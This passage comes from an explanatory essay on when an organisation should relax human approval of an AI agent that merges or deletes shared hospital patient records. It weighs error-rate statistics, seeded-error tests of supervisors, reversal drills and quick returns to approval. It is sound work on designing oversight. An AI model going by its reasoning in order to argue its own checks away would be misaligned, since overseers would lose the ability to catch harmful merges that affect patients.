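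That range may be too wide to choose a mode. Suppose a merge has the same illustrative values as before but a residual harm of 20%. Approval then prevents $2 of loss if the agent is wrong 1% of the time and $12 if it is wrong 6% of the time. Approval costs $4, so either mode could be cheaper. With 2,000 cases and the same observed error rate, the interval would narrow to roughly 2.3% to 3.8%, and approval would be worth its cost throughout that range.

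The researchers didn't sample the cases where both matching systems fully agreed, because they assumed those results were correct. A shouldn't assume this before relaxing approval, since two systems could make the same wrong match for twins.

Finding no errors can also be falsely reassuring. If the agent has an error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance is at least 5% when p is below about 3/n, so after 300 deletions without an error, the true rate could still be about 1%.

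A also needs evidence about its own staff and the rest of the network. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners about using AI in software engineering. It proposes that an agent's authority should match the oversight and other safeguards around it, because a mismatch brings either serious risk or needless friction. The paper doesn't test this proposal, and the interviews didn't concern shared records, but comparing approval with override leads to a similar conclusion. If C starts copying every merge immediately, residual harm rises and approval may become the better mode even though A's agent hasn't changed.

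Before moving an action to override, A should therefore have:

- an error rate measured on a large random sample, including the hard cases
- a seeded-error test showing how many mistakes its supervisor catches during ordinary work
- a practice reversal that measures how long it takes to correct every organisation's copy
- agreement from the record holders and confirmation that the law allows the change

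A high approval rate can't replace any of these, because the approver may simply have stopped looking. If the test shows that she catches few errors, switching to override will fix the problem only if the supervisor catches more and can repair the harm.

A can start with a narrow group of actions, such as merges with very high scores and matching first names, and keep approval for the rest. A should restart the trial if there is a new version of the agent, a new source of records or a new recipient, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

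A should need much less evidence to return to approval than to leave it. One serious error, a failed reversal or a clear rise in corrections is enough for A to return while staff investigate. If the warning was false, A has lost some time and paid for extra reviews, but if A waits for a large sample while the agent keeps making bad merges, other hospitals may use the wrongly merged records before anyone intervenes.

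Returning to approval works only if A still has people who can do it well. This is another reason to keep a proportion of decisions for people, as Reid and colleagues advise. A should also keep enough staff for a sudden return to approval.
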